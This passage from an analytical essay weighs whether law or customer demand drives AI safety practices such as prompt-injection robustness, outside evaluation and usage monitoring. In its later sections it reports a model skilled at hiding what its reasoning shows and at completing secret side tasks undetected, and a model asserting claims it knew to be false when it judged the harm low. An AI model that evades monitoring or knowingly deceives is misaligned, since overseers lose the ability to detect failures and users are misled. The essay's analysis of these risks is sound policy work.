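The second row is marked "possibly" because the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But hidden instructions are not among the Code of Practice's four risks, although an attacker could use them in a cyberattack. The AI Act's robustness duty also hasn't taken effect, and Fable 5 had already set a record on Gray Swan's test in June, before the Commission's powers began.

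Comparing models across regions is a weak test of whether regulation changed how they were trained. Training a separate model for each region would be expensive, so a developer that changed its training to satisfy the EU would probably sell the same model everywhere. It can more easily limit a filter or a data policy to one region, as Meta did when it postponed training on Europeans' posts.

Companies' explanations are also unreliable. Guo and colleagues cite no legal duty, but engineers seldom give legal reasons for their research, even if their company's lawyers support the work. A company selling to banks, by contrast, has an incentive to mention regulation because it makes the product look necessary. OpenAI lists "regulatory obligations", customer trust and competitive advantage as reasons for protecting customers' data.

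The case that law creates demand is strongest for outside evaluation. Anthropic says it engages outside evaluators as part of its compliance framework for California's law and the EU Code. Their findings contribute to its release decisions. But Anthropic had already let Britain's institute test a model before release in 2024, when neither set of rules applied. The rules probably made an existing practice more formal and harder to abandon. This fits the Code, which sets a stricter standard for evaluations than for mitigations.

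### What customers notice

An optimist could conclude that these properties don't need much help from the law. A company won't give an agent access to its email if a stranger can take control of the agent, so developers with more robust agents win business. Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities for agents, and it publishes a chart comparing its models with rivals'. A model that keeps to the customer's instructions is also a better product.

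A sceptic could reply that customers pay only to prevent failures they notice, and the Fable 5.1 release gives this some support. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against the new model about a fifth as often as against Opus 5. Yet Anthropic also found it among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

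An obedient model can also benefit the business that buys it at someone else's expense. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. A shop might like a sales assistant that does this even though shoppers would not.

The sceptics' view doesn't fully explain why Anthropic imposed 30-day retention, which customers disliked and no law specifically required. It may have acted on its own safety aims, or feared the consequences of an undetected attack. A developer can evidently pay for monitoring that its customers don't want, but Anthropic had to redesign the arrangement within 12 weeks.

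That redesign may change what customers notice. Anthropic's system, which entered public beta in November, can flag agents that exceed their users' intentions as well as deliberate misuse (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Customers can send the alerts to their existing security software. If a bank gets ten justified alerts a month from one model and two from another doing the same work, it has a reason to switch to the second, and the first model's developer has a reason to retrain it. This depends on the monitoring catching the failures, which will become harder if models get better at hiding them.
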